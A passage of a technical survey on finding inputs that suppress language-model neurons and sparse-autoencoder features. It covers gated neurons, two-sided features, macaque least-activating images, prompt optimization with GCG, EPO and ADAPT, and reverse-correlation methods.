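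Kong and colleagues also examined a single neuron in Pythia 1.4B, which uses GELU. They looked for pairs of tokens that had similar inputs but received very different values from the neuron. Most of the ten clearest pairs involved grammatical words, such as "for" and "the", and in eight of the ten both values were negative. GELU moves the lower value of such a pair close to zero but keeps more of the higher one, as with −3 and −1 in the toy feature.

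Pairs with two negative values were less common in Llama, where the most separated pairs usually had one positive and one negative value. Clamping damaged grammar more in layers with more negative pairs, but Kong and colleagues consider this only suggestive, because clamping removes the difference between two negative values.

A fall from one negative value to a lower one can affect what a model with GELU or SiLU computes, so it is relevant to mapping suppression. Kong and colleagues did not test which earlier words lower these neurons' values, so their experiments do not identify any suppressors.

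### Neurons with two factors

In Llama, Mistral, Qwen and many other current models, each MLP neuron has two sets of input weights. One produces a gate value *g*, the other produces a value *u*, and the neuron outputs SiLU(*g*) × *u*. Either factor can be negative, so the output can be any positive or negative number. Kong and colleagues clamped *g* in these models.

A suppressor can act on either factor, with different effects. Suppose the trigger gives *g* = 2 and *u* = 1, for an output of 1.76. A word that lowers *g* to −1 changes the output to −0.27, which nearly switches the neuron off. A word that lowers *u* to −1 changes the output to −1.76, so the neuron's effect is equally strong but in the opposite direction. If *u* was already negative, closing the gate raises the output towards zero. An experimenter needs to record both factors to distinguish these cases.

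In *GLUScope*, Gerstner and Schütze (2026) built a tool for examining neurons of this kind. They ran OLMo-7B on about 20 million tokens and counted how often each neuron showed each of the four sign combinations. For each combination, the tool shows the texts with the most extreme values.

Their worked example is a neuron in the model's last layer whose output makes the word "again" more likely. The neuron multiplies two factors, each computed with its own set of input weights, and both sets point roughly opposite to "again". If "again" is already a likely next word, both factors should therefore be negative, so their product is positive and the neuron makes "again" even more likely.

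Gerstner and Schütze expected the two factors to usually have the same sign, but the gate was positive and the second factor negative in 67.7 per cent of cases, most clearly before adverbs such as "meanwhile" and "instead". Both factors were negative in only 17.34 per cent of cases, but the top examples of these had the clearest relation to "again". It was often the actual next word or a plausible one, for instance after "once". They found no obvious pattern when both factors were positive. The usual list of texts with the highest outputs would have come from those cases and missed the connection with "again". The researchers picked this one neuron as an illustration, so it does not show how common such neurons are.

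In *Disentangling MLP Neuron Weights in Vocabulary Space*, Avrahamy, Gur-Arieh and Geva (2026) describe a neuron's positive and negative activations separately. They treat the gate as controlling whether the neuron is active and the second factor as controlling the sign. This approximation is reasonable when the gate is open, but it would miss the "again" neuron's clearest behaviour, which occurs when the gate is negative.

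Negative values can also show which language a neuron is specific to. Researchers usually look for language-specific neurons by counting how often each neuron's activation is positive in each language. *Distribution-aware Language Neuron Identification in Multilingual Large Language Models* (2026) instead compares the full distributions of activations, including negative ones, and selects neurons whose distributions for one language or a small group of languages differ from the rest. The study recorded SiLU(*g*) for seven languages. For some neurons, the English values formed a separate cluster below zero, which a count of positive activations would not show.

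To test the selected neurons in Llama 3.1 8B, the researchers replaced their activations with the average for the other languages. For the English neurons, this raised the model's prediction loss on English Wikipedia text by 1.47, while intervening on the English neurons chosen by two older methods did no measurable damage. Averaged over all seven languages, intervening on the new method's neurons did 4.9 times as much damage per neuron as intervening on those chosen by one of the older methods. Some of this improvement may come from differences among positive values, which the new method uses along with negative ones. A neuron's value may be lower on English because English suppresses it or because the other six languages excite it, and telling these apart requires a neutral baseline.

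Some recent work treats the positive and negative sides of a neuron's activation as separate units, called "neuron poles" (inneratom-ai, *LLMs are not already clean, part 1*, 2026). A neuron with two unrelated jobs, one on each side of zero, would therefore count as two poles with one job each. In the essay *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* (October 2026), Cammarata estimates that roughly 90 per cent of poles in Qwen3-32B have one main job and about 7 per cent have two related ones. These figures come from preliminary audits and depend on how many weak activations one includes. If they are roughly right, a strongly negative value often means that the neuron is doing its other job, and an experimenter should check for this before describing the input as a suppressor.

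*Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026), a companion study of Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, found that neurons have most of their influence when their activation is above the 97th percentile or below the 3rd. Setting the weakest 92.2 per cent of activations to zero on each pass through the model raised its loss by only 2.9 per cent. Partial decreases may therefore rarely matter in Qwen, but the result does not hold equally for other models. With the same limit on the rise in loss, inneratom-ai had to keep between 21.5 and 37.9 per cent of the neurons in the Gemma 3 models, compared with about 7.8 per cent in Qwen.

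### Two-sided features in sparse autoencoders

Features in ReLU, JumpReLU and top-k SAEs cannot have negative activations. Zhu, Khalili and Zhu (2025), in *AbsTopK*, argue that this splits concepts with two opposite sides, such as male and female, into separate features or loses one side. Their AbsTopK SAE keeps the *k* pre-activations furthest from zero, whatever their sign. In one example, a feature had a positive activation for "man" and a negative one for "woman" in otherwise identical sentences.

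Zhu and colleagues trained SAEs on four language models and found that AbsTopK reconstructed the models' activations more accurately than top-k and JumpReLU at most levels of sparsity. Adjusting AbsTopK features in one layer of Qwen3-4B raised its score on HarmBench, a safety benchmark, from 17.0 to 81.3, compared with 78.2 for top-k features, and reduced the model's general knowledge slightly less. AbsTopK may do better partly because allowing negative feature values doubles the number of directions an SAE of a given size can represent.

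A negative activation for "woman" does not show that "woman" suppresses the feature's response to "man", because the two words were in different sentences, one in place of the other. Testing for suppression would require adding "woman" before "man" in the same text and measuring the feature's response at "man".

Ordinary SAEs sometimes use two features to represent the two sides of a direction. Sun and colleagues studied dense features, which are active on more than 10 per cent of tokens, mainly in SAEs trained on Gemma 2 2B. To find opposed pairs, they multiplied the cosine similarity of two features' encoder directions by that of their decoder directions. Exact opposites score 1, because both similarities are −1. Most features active on more than 30 per cent of tokens scored above 0.9 with another feature.

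These pairs seem to come from the model rather than from SAE training. When Sun and colleagues removed the dense features' directions from the model's activity and trained a new SAE on what remained, it learned almost no dense features. But less active features had lower scores, so the splitting that Zhu and colleagues describe may be uncommon among the sparse features that make up most of an SAE.

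If a feature has an opposed partner, a text that silences it may have moved the model's activity in the opposite direction along the same line. An experimenter can check for a partner before running any texts, because the score requires only the SAE's weights. Subtracting one feature's activation from the other's gives one signal that can be positive or negative. This signal is still zero wherever neither feature passes its threshold, but the projection provides a signal there.

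Some pairs also change meaning from one text to another. A pair in layer 12 appeared to distinguish facts about a casino from the search for a buyer in one text, and healthcare from a press conference in another. Sun and colleagues increased one side or the other and asked a language model which side's examples the resulting text resembled. The answer was "unclear" in 4.3 per cent of cases when the examples came from the same text, and in 71.1 per cent when they came from other texts. A suppressor found for such a feature in one text may well not work in another.

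### Negative values, suppressors and suppressed outputs

Three claims are easy to confuse: that a feature has a negative side, that an input suppresses the feature, and that the feature suppresses an output. Each needs different evidence, and any can be true without the others.

A feature has a negative side if differences among its negative values matter to the model or carry a meaning of their own. Kong and colleagues tested for this by clamping the negative values. A feature can have a negative side without a suppressor; for example, the "again" neuron's output is usually negative on ordinary text.

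An input suppresses a feature if adding it to a text that contains the trigger lowers the feature's value. The toy feature has a suppressor, but ReLU prevents the feature's value from going below zero, so later layers have no negative values to use.

Whether a feature suppresses an output depends on what it adds to the residual stream. *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026) describes how an MLP neuron adds its activation multiplied by one fixed vector. Avrahamy and colleagues compare such vectors with the model's vocabulary to find which tokens the neuron makes more or less likely. A highly active neuron can therefore make certain words less likely, even if nothing in the text suppresses the neuron itself.

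When the activation is negative, these effects reverse. The companion piece, *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026), gives the example of a neuron in Llama 3.1 8B whose gate is open only when its activation is negative. The neuron then adds the reverse of its vector, which makes the token "John" more likely in texts about two unrelated facts, the names of a password-cracking program (John the Ripper) and of the fourth Gospel's author. An existing automated description of when the neuron activates does not mention John. To weaken this neuron's support for "John", an input would have to raise its activation towards zero.

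## Searching for the inputs with the lowest response

Once a signal can fall below its baseline, an experimenter can search for the inputs that lower it most in two ways. One is to rank a large dataset by response and read the bottom of the list. The other is optimization, which starts from an arbitrary input and changes it step by step to lower the response. Ranking can only find inputs that are already in the dataset. Optimization can find inputs that lower the response further, but they may be ones that would never occur naturally.

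### Least activating images in monkey visual cortex

Neuroscientists have used both methods on macaque monkeys. They recorded from 453 neurons in the primary visual cortex (V1) and 394 in V4, using two monkeys for each area. V4 is an intermediate area whose neurons respond to more complex shapes, textures and colours. The monkeys kept their eyes on a fixed point while a new image appeared every 120 milliseconds, and they saw 7,500 to 15,000 different images in a session.

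That is still a small sample for finding extremes, so the researchers trained digital twins. Each twin combined a network pretrained to classify images with a small part, specific to one neuron, that converted the network's activity into a predicted firing rate. They kept a neuron only if its twin's predictions for new images correlated above 0.4 with the neuron's average recorded responses. This left 443 V1 neurons (98 per cent of those recorded) and 205 V4 neurons (52 per cent). The researchers then predicted each neuron's response to 1.2 million photographs and ranked the photographs by predicted response. They also synthesized images by starting from random noise and repeatedly changing the image in the direction that most lowered (or raised) the predicted response.

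The work on normalization showed that contrast can change a neuron's response regardless of what the image contains, so the researchers scaled all images to the same overall contrast within the receptive field. This control is imperfect because two images with equal overall contrast can still differ in the contrast that affects a particular neuron.

The least activating images were as structured as the most activating ones. For V1 neurons, they differed from the preferred pattern in orientation, stripe width, the position of the light and dark parts, or texture, and often in several of these at once. A grating at right angles to the preferred one, the standard mask in earlier experiments, was only one of many possibilities. For V4 neurons, the least activating images contained particular contours, colours or textures that differed from the preferred ones.

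The researchers simulated a simple cell and a complex cell to check whether textbook cells would give the same result. The simple cell's least activating images had its preferred orientation, but with the light and dark stripes shifted. The complex cell's least activating images had nothing obvious in common. Neither simulated cell matched the recorded neurons.

The researchers also measured how similar the images were, using a network trained to reproduce human similarity judgements. The ten least activating images for a neuron resembled one another more than they resembled random images. The difference was significant for all 168 V4 neurons in this analysis and for 281 of 315 V1 neurons.

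A twin might predict strong responses well and weak ones badly, so the researchers checked the low end separately. For each neuron, they picked the image with the lowest predicted response from the test images the monkeys had seen (75 for V1 and 150 for V4). The recorded responses to these images were also low, and below baseline. They then tested the ranked and synthesized images on independently trained models, which for V4 had a completely different architecture. These models also placed the least activating images near the bottom of a set of 200,000 images with matched contrast. The synthesized images have been tested only on models, not on the monkeys.

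The images that ranked lowest for one neuron often ranked near the top or bottom for other neurons, including neurons in the other monkey, so a pattern that suppresses one neuron often excites another. Mouse recordings from V1 and two neighbouring areas gave similar results. For a language model, this suggests checking which other features are active on the inputs that lower a feature most, since those features' labels may help describe what suppresses it.

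### Why the search needs a raised baseline

The checks on the low end succeeded only for neurons that the researchers called non-sparse. They sorted neurons by the skewness of their responses, which is high when a neuron responds strongly to a few images and hardly at all to the rest. They classed neurons with a skewness below 2 as non-sparse, although skewness varied continuously and they chose the cut-off for convenience. These neurons tended to fire faster than sparse ones when the screen was plain grey, and natural images both raised and lowered their firing rates from that baseline.

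A raised baseline does the work that a second stimulus did for Kuffler and Bonds, so a single image can reveal a decrease.

For sparse neurons, the image with the lowest predicted response could fall almost anywhere in the ranking of recorded responses, because most images left the firing rate near a low baseline and the lowest response differed little from an ordinary one. The twins still predicted these neurons' strongest responses well.

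Another analysis supports the same conclusion. The researchers tried to predict each V4 neuron's response to an image from the image's similarity to the neuron's most activating image and to its least activating image. Together, these two similarities explained 23 per cent of the variance for non-sparse neurons and 13 per cent for sparse ones. Replacing the least activating image with a random one made the predictions worse for non-sparse neurons but hardly affected those for sparse neurons. Even for non-sparse neurons, most of the variance remained unexplained, so the two images only roughly summarise what such a neuron does.

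SAE features are sparse by design, and far sparser than the cut-off. For a feature that is simply on or off, and on for a share *p* of tokens, the skewness is

(1 − 2*p*) / √(*p*(1 − *p*))

The skewness falls below 2 only when the feature is on for more than about 15 per cent of tokens. A feature that is on for one token in a thousand has a skewness of about 32. Ranking a million tokens by that feature's activation would leave about 999,000 of them tied at zero, so the "fifteen lowest" would be an arbitrary fifteen of these.

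Ranking by pre-activation breaks the ties and, for the toy feature, puts the suppressor alone at the bottom, with −3. But pre-activations also need something like the contrast control, because they depend on the overall size of the model's activity as well as its direction. Suppose a feature's encoder weights have length 1 and its constant is zero. A token whose activity has length 10 and a cosine similarity of −0.2 with those weights gets a pre-activation of −2. Another token, with length 3 and a cosine similarity of −0.6, gets −1.8. The first token ranks lower although its activity points much less against the feature. An experimenter could also rank by cosine similarity and look for inputs near the bottom of both lists.

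### Describing the low end in words

After the inputs are ranked, someone still has to work out what the examples have in common. *Letting the Neural Code Speak* (Lad, Franke and colleagues, 2026) automated this step for macaque neurons using digital twins. A language model, Gemini 3.0 Pro, wrote a detailed caption for each image. It then used the captions of a neuron's 15 most and 15 least activating images to describe what excites and what suppresses the neuron.

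To test the descriptions, the researchers had an image generator make pictures from them and used the twin to predict the neuron's responses. The generator did not reliably draw patterns at the right position, size or angle, so they also shifted, resized and rotated each picture to find the version with the most extreme predicted response. This adjustment can lower the response to almost any picture, so they adjusted random images in the same way as a control.

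The table shows the percentage of neurons for which the best picture reached each part of the range of responses to natural images. The rows for low responses include only non-sparse neurons, 166 in V4 and 343 in V1.

| Area | Predicted response | Pictures from descriptions | Random images |
|---|---|---|---|
| V4 | above 95th percentile | 96.1 | 8.8 |
| V4 | below 5th percentile | 97.6 | 13.3 |
| V4 | below 1st percentile | 78.9 | 0.0 |
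| V1 | above 95th percentile | 96.1 | 8.1 |
| V1 | below 10th percentile | 59.5 | 43.8 |
| V1 | below 5th percentile | 56.6 | 23.5 |
| V1 | below 1st percentile | 47.8 | 4.0 |

In V4, descriptions of the low end worked as well as descriptions of the high end, but in V1 the low-end descriptions worked for little more than half of the neurons. These V1 descriptions seem to have mostly either worked well or failed outright, since about four fifths of the neurons that reached the lowest 10 per cent also reached the lowest 1 per cent.

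Lad and colleagues suggest two possible reasons for the V1 failures. The first is that an image can fail to suit a V1 neuron in many unrelated ways, which a single description may not cover. The second is that words and image generators may be too imprecise for exact orientations and stripe widths. The second explanation fits poorly with the results for high responses, where the V1 descriptions worked for 96 per cent of neurons even though the target is narrower. If the first explanation is right, a language model feature with several unrelated suppressors would need several descriptions, and an experimenter should group the lowest-ranked texts before labelling them.

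The researchers measured success only on the twins, so an error in a twin could affect both the choice of images and the score. The captioning model, the image generator and the V4 twin were also trained on similar photographs. Random images did much worse on the same twins, so biases the models shared cannot explain the whole result. But those biases may have made the success rates higher than they would be for other kinds of image, or in the monkeys themselves.

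The same loop would be simpler for a language model. Its inputs are already text, so they need no captions, and the experimenter can measure the feature directly instead of relying on a twin. A labelling model would receive the contexts with the lowest pre-activations alongside the usual top examples and describe each set. Another model would write new texts from the description of the low set, and the experimenter would check whether their pre-activations fall below the 5th percentile more often than those of random texts. This proposal would need only small changes to existing labelling procedures.

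### Low responses that people could not predict

*Understanding Inhibition through Maximally Tense Images* (Hamblin, Saha and colleagues, 2024) gives reasons to doubt that the lowest responses are informative. It studies InceptionV1, an image classifier that uses ReLU. Because a ReLU hides differences among negative values from later layers, training doesn't favor large negative values. Negative weights are useful because they cancel excitation that would otherwise activate the feature wrongly. For example, a banana feature might need them to avoid responding to a duck's bill. An image with the lowest possible pre-activation may contain nothing that excites the feature, and so nothing for the negative weights to cancel.

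The images supported this argument. In the network's first layer, a feature's least activating images looked roughly like its most activating ones with the colours reversed, such as black above orange instead of orange above black. In late layers, the two sets seemed unrelated.

Hamblin and colleagues then tested whether people could see a relationship between the images that strongly activate a feature and the image that activates it least. They recruited 48 participants and chose 15 features from each of an early, a middle and a late layer. In each trial, a participant studied six images that strongly activated a feature, then looked at nine others: another strongly activating image, the feature's least activating image, and seven images with moderate activation values. The participant had to pick out the strongly activating image and the least activating one, and received the correct answers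 after each trial. People identified the strongly activating image well in all three layers. They were significantly better at identifying the least activating image in the early layer than in the other two, where they found it hard.

These results conflict less with the macaque results than they seem to. The macaque researchers asked whether a neuron's least activating images resemble one another, while Hamblin and colleagues asked whether people could work out a feature's least activating images from the ones it prefers. The least activating images can resemble one another even if people can't predict them from the preferred images. The macaque researchers also saw no consistent relationship between a neuron's most and least activating images. Hamblin and colleagues did not test for resemblance, which they could have done by showing participants several of a feature's least activating images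 and asking them to find another. Their experiment is good evidence against guessing a feature's suppressors by imagining the opposite of its label, but weak evidence that its least activating images have nothing in common.

The argument about training is harder to answer, because cortical neurons and ReLU units differ here. A neuron that slows from 20 spikes per second to 5 sends a different signal to the cells it connects to, but a ReLU unit outputs zero whether its pre-activation is −1 or −50. By this argument, a search for the lowest values should be more informative for MLP neurons with GELU or SiLU than for ReLU neurons, since Kong and colleagues found that differences among negative values affect what some GELU or SiLU neurons contribute.

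An SAE feature's low pre-activations are different because the model's training gave them no role of their own, although they reflect activity that later layers receive. For both ReLU neurons and SAE features, it seems safest to take candidate suppressors from the lowest-ranked inputs and test each one by adding it to text that contains the trigger. Hamblin and colleagues reached a similar conclusion and turned to images that excite and inhibit a feature at the same time.

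### Optimizing a prompt

Synthesizing an input is harder with text than with images. An optimizer can darken a pixel slightly, but it cannot make the word "bank" slightly more like "river", because there is no token in between. Greedy Coordinate Gradient (GCG), a method by Zou and colleagues, instead uses gradients to choose which whole tokens to try.

The list of numbers that a language model first assigns to a token is called its embedding. Running the model on a prompt and then working backwards gives the gradient *g* at each position, which measures how the feature's value would respond to a small change in the embedding there. The effect of replacing token *a* with token *b* is then roughly

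*g* · (*e*<sub>b</sub> − *e*<sub>a</sub>)

where *e*<sub>a</sub> and *e*<sub>b</sub> are the two embeddings. One backward pass provides this estimate for every token in the vocabulary at every position. But swapping one word for another is not a small change, so the estimate can be badly wrong, and GCG uses it only to draw up a shortlist. It picks a position, samples replacements from the tokens with the best estimates, runs the model on each new prompt and keeps the best one. Then it repeats the process.

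Prompts made this way are usually gibberish, a mixture of languages, punctuation and fragments of words. Evolutionary Prompt Optimization (EPO), by Thompson and colleagues, adds a penalty for text that the model considers improbable. It looks for the prompt *t* that maximizes

*f*(*t*) − *λH*(*t*)

where *f*(*t*) is the feature's value and *H*(*t*) is the prompt's average cross-entropy, which is higher when the model gives its tokens lower probabilities. The weight *λ* determines how much fluency counts. EPO works on a population of prompts with different values of *λ*, and at each step keeps the best candidate for each value. The final set runs from fluent prompts with modest activations to strange prompts with high ones.

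*ContextBench* (Graham, Stevinson and colleagues, 2025) tested EPO on 205 SAE features of Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3.1 8B. The features were chosen to vary in how often they are active, how many different words activate them, and whether they respond to single tokens or whole passages. The paper also introduced two variants of EPO. In one, GPT-4o periodically rewrites the prompts. In the other, a second model keeps the tokens with the highest activations and some chosen at random, and fills in the rest.

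Among prompts whose cross-entropy was in a range typical of human writing, the second variant produced a higher activation than the top dataset examples for 96.9 per cent of features. Plain EPO did so for about 95 per cent, and prompts that GPT-4o wrote from the feature's description and top examples did so for only 17.3 per cent. The optimized prompts sometimes revealed errors in the description. The top examples of one feature suggested that it responds to recent celebrities, but EPO's prompts about famous people from the past activated it more strongly. Dataset ranking had missed part of what this feature responds to, even at the high end, where ranking works best.

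*ADAPT* (Cardoso, Oliveira and Martins, 2025) compared methods on 486 features of Gemma 2 2B and found that GCG produced the higher activation more often than EPO did. In ContextBench, EPO had beaten GCG on 92.4 per cent of features. The results probably differ mainly because ContextBench counted only reasonably fluent prompts, which excluded most of GCG's, while *ADAPT* compared activations regardless of fluency. *ADAPT* also let GCG work on six prompts independently, whereas EPO's population tended to converge on small variations of a single prompt.

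The paper's own method, ADAPT, first builds several groups of prompts by adding likely next tokens and keeping the best results. It then improves the prompts by swapping tokens, choosing some replacements using gradients and others from the model's predictions. It keeps the groups separate during this step so that the prompts stay varied. ADAPT beat GCG on 70.4 per cent of features and EPO on 78.6 per cent.

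Cardoso and colleagues also investigated why these searches fail. The gradient estimates were noisy. Swaps with the best estimates were not much more likely to improve the prompt than others on the shortlist, although they included a disproportionate share of the large improvements. Runs that started from the same prompt often ended in different places, and their final activations typically differed by a fifth of the highest activation in the dataset. Fluency penalties did not help with either problem. Larger penalties lowered the activations that GCG reached, and three raters found prompts made with a moderate penalty no easier to interpret than those made without one.

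### Running the search downwards

Neither ContextBench nor ADAPT minimizes a feature's activation. Graham and colleagues mention finding inputs that suppress SAE features as a possible application, but ContextBench's SAE task only looks for high activations. ADAPT's objectives also maximize activation, including one that activates two features together. For a feature about the Marvel films and another about magnets, it found a prompt containing "Stark magnet", after the character Tony Stark. An objective that raises one feature's activation while lowering another's would be a natural extension.

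Reversing the sign of *f*(*t*) is usually not enough to find the inputs that most suppress a rectified feature. A sparse feature is zero on almost any starting prompt, which is already its lowest possible value. The gradient there is also zero, because a slight change to a pre-activation of −1 still gives an activation of 0. The estimated effect of every candidate swap is therefore zero, so the search has no basis for choosing between them. JumpReLU and top-k features have the same flat region.

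Starting from a prompt that activates the feature provides a gradient, but only until the activation reaches zero. Often the easiest way to reach zero is to replace the trigger. For a feature triggered by "bank", an optimizer could change "the bank approved the loan" to "the cat approved the loan", which would remove the activation without finding anything that suppresses the feature.

Minimizing the pre-activation restores the gradient below zero. This probably requires little new software, because Graham and colleagues report some negative normalized activations, which suggests that they recorded values before rectification. The pre-activation is also the better target for a neuron with GELU or SiLU. Minimizing the output of a SiLU would lead to a pre-activation of about −1.28, even if other inputs could push the pre-activation much lower.

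The optimizer could still remove the trigger. To minimize the toy feature's response, it must remove "bank" and "loan" and leave only "river". That prompt identifies the suppressor, but in a real model it would not show that "river" lowers the response to "bank". To show this, the optimizer must keep the trigger in place and change only the text before it.

Fluency may matter more when searching for low responses than for high ones. A prompt that strongly activates a feature usually contains the pattern that the feature responds to, which may be why raters could often interpret even GCG's gibberish when its activation was high. But many strange prompts could push the model's activity away from a feature's direction without containing anything that suppresses the feature in ordinary text.

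Using ADAPT's comparison by rank, an experimenter could check where an optimized prompt would fall among the fifteen lowest examples in a dataset. Like the suppression index, ADAPT's other measure, the ratio of the prompt's activation to the highest in the dataset, doesn't suit pre-activations well. Since runs from the same prompt can end with very different results, an experimenter should try many starting prompts before concluding that a feature has no suppressors.

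## Random stimuli and averaging

The searches in the previous section change an input step by step to lower the response. Physiologists also use reverse correlation, in which they show a neuron random stimuli, record its spikes, and then work out which parts of the stimuli affected its firing. They don't need to pick a candidate suppressor in advance, because the random stimuli vary every candidate at once.

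### White noise and the spike-triggered average

White noise is a stimulus whose parts vary randomly and independently of one another. In experiments on visual neurons, it is usually a flickering checkerboard in which each square takes a new random brightness many times a second. Simoncelli, Paninski and colleagues (2004), in *Characterization of Neural Responses with Stochastic Stimuli*, trace such experiments to the late 1960s.

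Suppose an experimenter shows 1,000 random patterns of 100 squares each. To study one square, they compare the mean response to the 500 or so patterns in which it was bright with the mean response to the rest. The other 99 squares vary independently of that one, so their effects tend to cancel out. The experimenter can reuse all 1,000 responses to study each square, whereas testing the squares one at a time would leave ten responses for each.

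Random patterns also serve the same purpose as Kuffler's second lamp, because many of them happen to light the centre of the receptive field.

The usual summary of the results is the spike-triggered average (STA), the mean of the stimuli that preceded spikes minus the mean of all the stimuli:

STA = (Σ *f*<sub>i</sub> *s*<sub>i</sub>) / (Σ *f*<sub>i</sub>) − *s*<sub>mean</sub>

Here *s*<sub>i</sub> lists the brightness of every square in stimulus *i*, and *f*<sub>i</sub> is the number of spikes that followed. A negative entry in the average marks a square that tended to be darker than usual before a spike. Each stimulus list also has to cover the recent past, so it can be long. Chichilnisky (2001), in *A simple white noise analysis of neuronal light responses*, gives the example of a display with 256 pixels, three colours and 15 time steps, which needs 11,520 numbers per stimulus. Estimating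 more numbers requires recording more spikes.

For a language model feature, the activation replaces the spike count. The sum of pre-activations can be zero or negative, which makes it a poor divisor. The experimenter can instead compute the covariance between the pre-activation and each part of the input, which has the same sign as that part's average effect.

### The model behind the average

The STA has a precise meaning if the neuron fits the linear-nonlinear-Poisson (LNP) model, which has three stages. The neuron first multiplies each part of the stimulus *s* by a weight and adds up the products, giving *w* · *s*, where the list of weights *w* is the neuron's filter. A nonlinear function *N*, such as a threshold, then turns this sum into a firing rate. Finally, the neuron fires spikes at random at that rate, regardless of when it last fired. The last stage doesn't apply to a feature,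 which always returns the same value for the same input.

Under this model, the STA is proportional to *w* if the stimulus distribution is spherically symmetric, meaning that the probability of a stimulus depends on its length as a vector but not on its direction. Gaussian noise with the same variance in every part meets this condition. Chichilnisky's proof pairs each stimulus with its mirror image on the other side of the line that runs along *w*. The two are equally likely, and they have the same value of *w* · *s*, so they produce the same average response. When the experimenter adds them together, their sideways parts cancel and the sum lies along *w*. The whole average consists of such pairs, so it lies along *w* as well, whatever the shape of *N*. (The exception is an *N* that leaves the average at zero.)

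Other kinds of noise can give the wrong filter. Simoncelli and colleagues simulated a neuron whose response rises along an S-shaped curve, and tested it with noise in which only one pixel at a time differs from grey and with noise whose values are uniformly distributed. Both produced a biased spike-triggered average (STA), and more data would not have corrected it.

Once the experimenter has *w*, they can plot the response against *w* · *s* to find *N*. A neuron's responses scatter around this curve partly because its spikes are noisy. For a feature, any scatter that remains once the estimate of *w* has settled means that the response depends on more than one weighted sum, so the plot directly checks whether the model fits.

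### What the average shows and what it misses

An input that lowers the response whenever it is present gets a negative entry in the STA. For one on-centre cell in Chichilnisky's recordings from the macaque retina, the average stimulus 45 milliseconds before a spike was bright in the centre, with a weak surrounding ring darker than the mean. The same average therefore showed both the centre and the antagonistic surround that Kuffler had mapped with pairs of spots.

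The STA misses an input that suppresses firing equally whether it is positive or negative. If a bright patch and a dark patch in the same place both halve the firing rate, the remaining spikes follow bright and dark patches equally often, so the average there is grey. *Spike-triggered neural characterization*, by Schwartz, Pillow and colleagues, describes suppressive directions in which a large value of either sign makes a spike less likely. The STA would also miss the suppression that Levick, Cleland and Dubin found in the LGN, which came equally from light and dark.

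The STA can miss excitation in the same way. *Neural Logic, Invariance, and the Retina* (2026) simulated a unit with an ordinary one-sided response and a unit that responds equally to a stimulus and its negative. The STA's correlation with the true filter was 0.990 for the first unit and 0.061 for the second. Second-order analysis, which uses the spread of the stimuli as well as their mean, recovered the second filter.

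Changing the point around which the noise varies can sometimes help. *Reverse correlation* (2020), an essay on the links between this method and machine learning, cites an experiment by Movshon and colleagues on complex cells. They kept one line on in the middle of the receptive field and mapped the effect of adding a second line. This gave a usable linear map of the cell, which a plain average would have missed.

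Words don't have positive and negative versions, so a word that suppresses a feature in every context always has a negative average effect. But if a word lowers the feature in some contexts and raises it in others, these effects can cancel out in the average. Noise in the model's internal activity can have either sign, so the original problem returns there. A large disturbance in almost any direction can suppress an unrelated neuron through the model's rescaling step, and the average would not show it.

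### The toy feature with random inputs

The toy feature's response is 2*t* + *c* − 2*s* − 1, or zero if that is negative. Suppose each of the three inputs is present in a random half of the samples. The response is then 1 in one eighth of the samples, 2 in another eighth and 0 in the rest. The mean effect of an input is the mean response with it minus the mean response without it. For the suppressor, this is 0 − 0.75 = −0.75.

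The table shows how the mean effects change with the frequency of the trigger. The helper and the suppressor are still present half the time.

| Trigger present | Effect of *t* | Effect of *c* | Effect of *s* |
|---|---|---|---|
| half the time | +0.75 | +0.25 | −0.75 |
| once in 1,000 samples | +0.75 | +0.0005 | −0.0015 |
| always | not measurable | +0.5 | −1.5 |

When the trigger is present in half the samples, about 20 samples are enough for the suppressor's effect to reach three times its standard error. When the trigger is present in only one in 1,000, the experimenter needs about 20,000. Real text requires even more samples because the suppressor is rare too. If the trigger and suppressor each appear independently once in 1,000 samples, they appear together once in a million. Keeping the trigger in every sample makes the effect as large as it can be.

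Averaging also distorts the relative weights. In the first row the effects are in the ratio 3 : 1 : −3, while the true weights are 2 : 1 : −2, so the helper seems less important than it is. The STA has the same ratio as the effects, since its entries (0.5, 0.17 and −0.5) are the mean effects divided by 1.5. The distortion arises because inputs that are either present or absent are not spherically symmetric. Vision researchers often use binary noise anyway, assuming that the filter changes little from one pixel to the next. Many pixels then contribute a little each, and their sum behaves much like Gaussian noise. This approximation does not hold for a feature that depends on two or three words. The signs are still correct here, and they matter more than the ratios to someone looking for suppressors.

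When the signal is the pre-activation, the mean effects are exactly 2, 1 and −2, no matter how rare the trigger is. But if "river" lowers a real feature's pre-activation only at the word "bank", random text will hide the suppression in the pre-activation too.

### Four kinds of noise for a language model

White noise is easy to define on a screen because every pixel has a brightness, but it has no obvious equivalent in text. The four candidates below differ in their assumptions and in how far their inputs are from the text the model normally processes.

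**Random token strings** are the closest to a flickering checkerboard. The experimenter draws every token at random from the vocabulary, which produces gibberish. The method assumes that words matter individually and not as part of a phrase or an argument, but it assumes nothing about which words matter. Many features do respond to isolated tokens. In one SAE that *Tokenized SAEs* (2025) examined, 76 per cent of features needed only a single token to activate. *Do Sparse Autoencoders Identify Reasoning Features in Language Models?* (2026) found that between 30 and 78 per cent of the features tested, depending on the model, layer and dataset, got more than half of their total activation from their top 30 tokens.

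Random strings rarely contain any particular token. With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, about one in 5,000 random 20-token strings contains "bank", and about one in 50 million contains "river" with "bank" anywhere after it. Random strings would more often activate a feature that responds to many wordings, and *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces* (2026) found that some SAE features respond to a concept across many words. But features that need a meaningful passage would hardly ever be active.

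**Random masking** removes randomly chosen words from a real passage. For example, we could keep "bank" in the sentence "The loan for the house by the river came from the bank" and remove each of the other words with probability one half. If the real feature behaved like the toy one, it would be inactive on the full sentence and active whenever "river" was missing. Every sample is informative because it contains the trigger, "bank", as in the last row of the table.

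Masking a word may not be a fair way to measure its effect, because the remaining words often don't form a sentence and deleting the word moves them closer together. Replacing masked words with a padding token keeps the other words in position but fills the text with a symbol that may rarely have appeared in such places in the model's training data. Choosing between masking tokens and masking whole sentences involves a trade-off similar to choosing the pixel size of a visual stimulus. Simoncelli and colleagues point out that small pixels mean more numbers to estimate and a weaker stimulus, while large ones give a coarse map.

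More seriously, masking can only reveal suppressors that are already in the passage. Top-activating examples tend to lack suppressors, so masking parts of them would mostly reveal what strengthens the response. The experimenter should instead start with passages that contain the trigger but produce a weak response or none.

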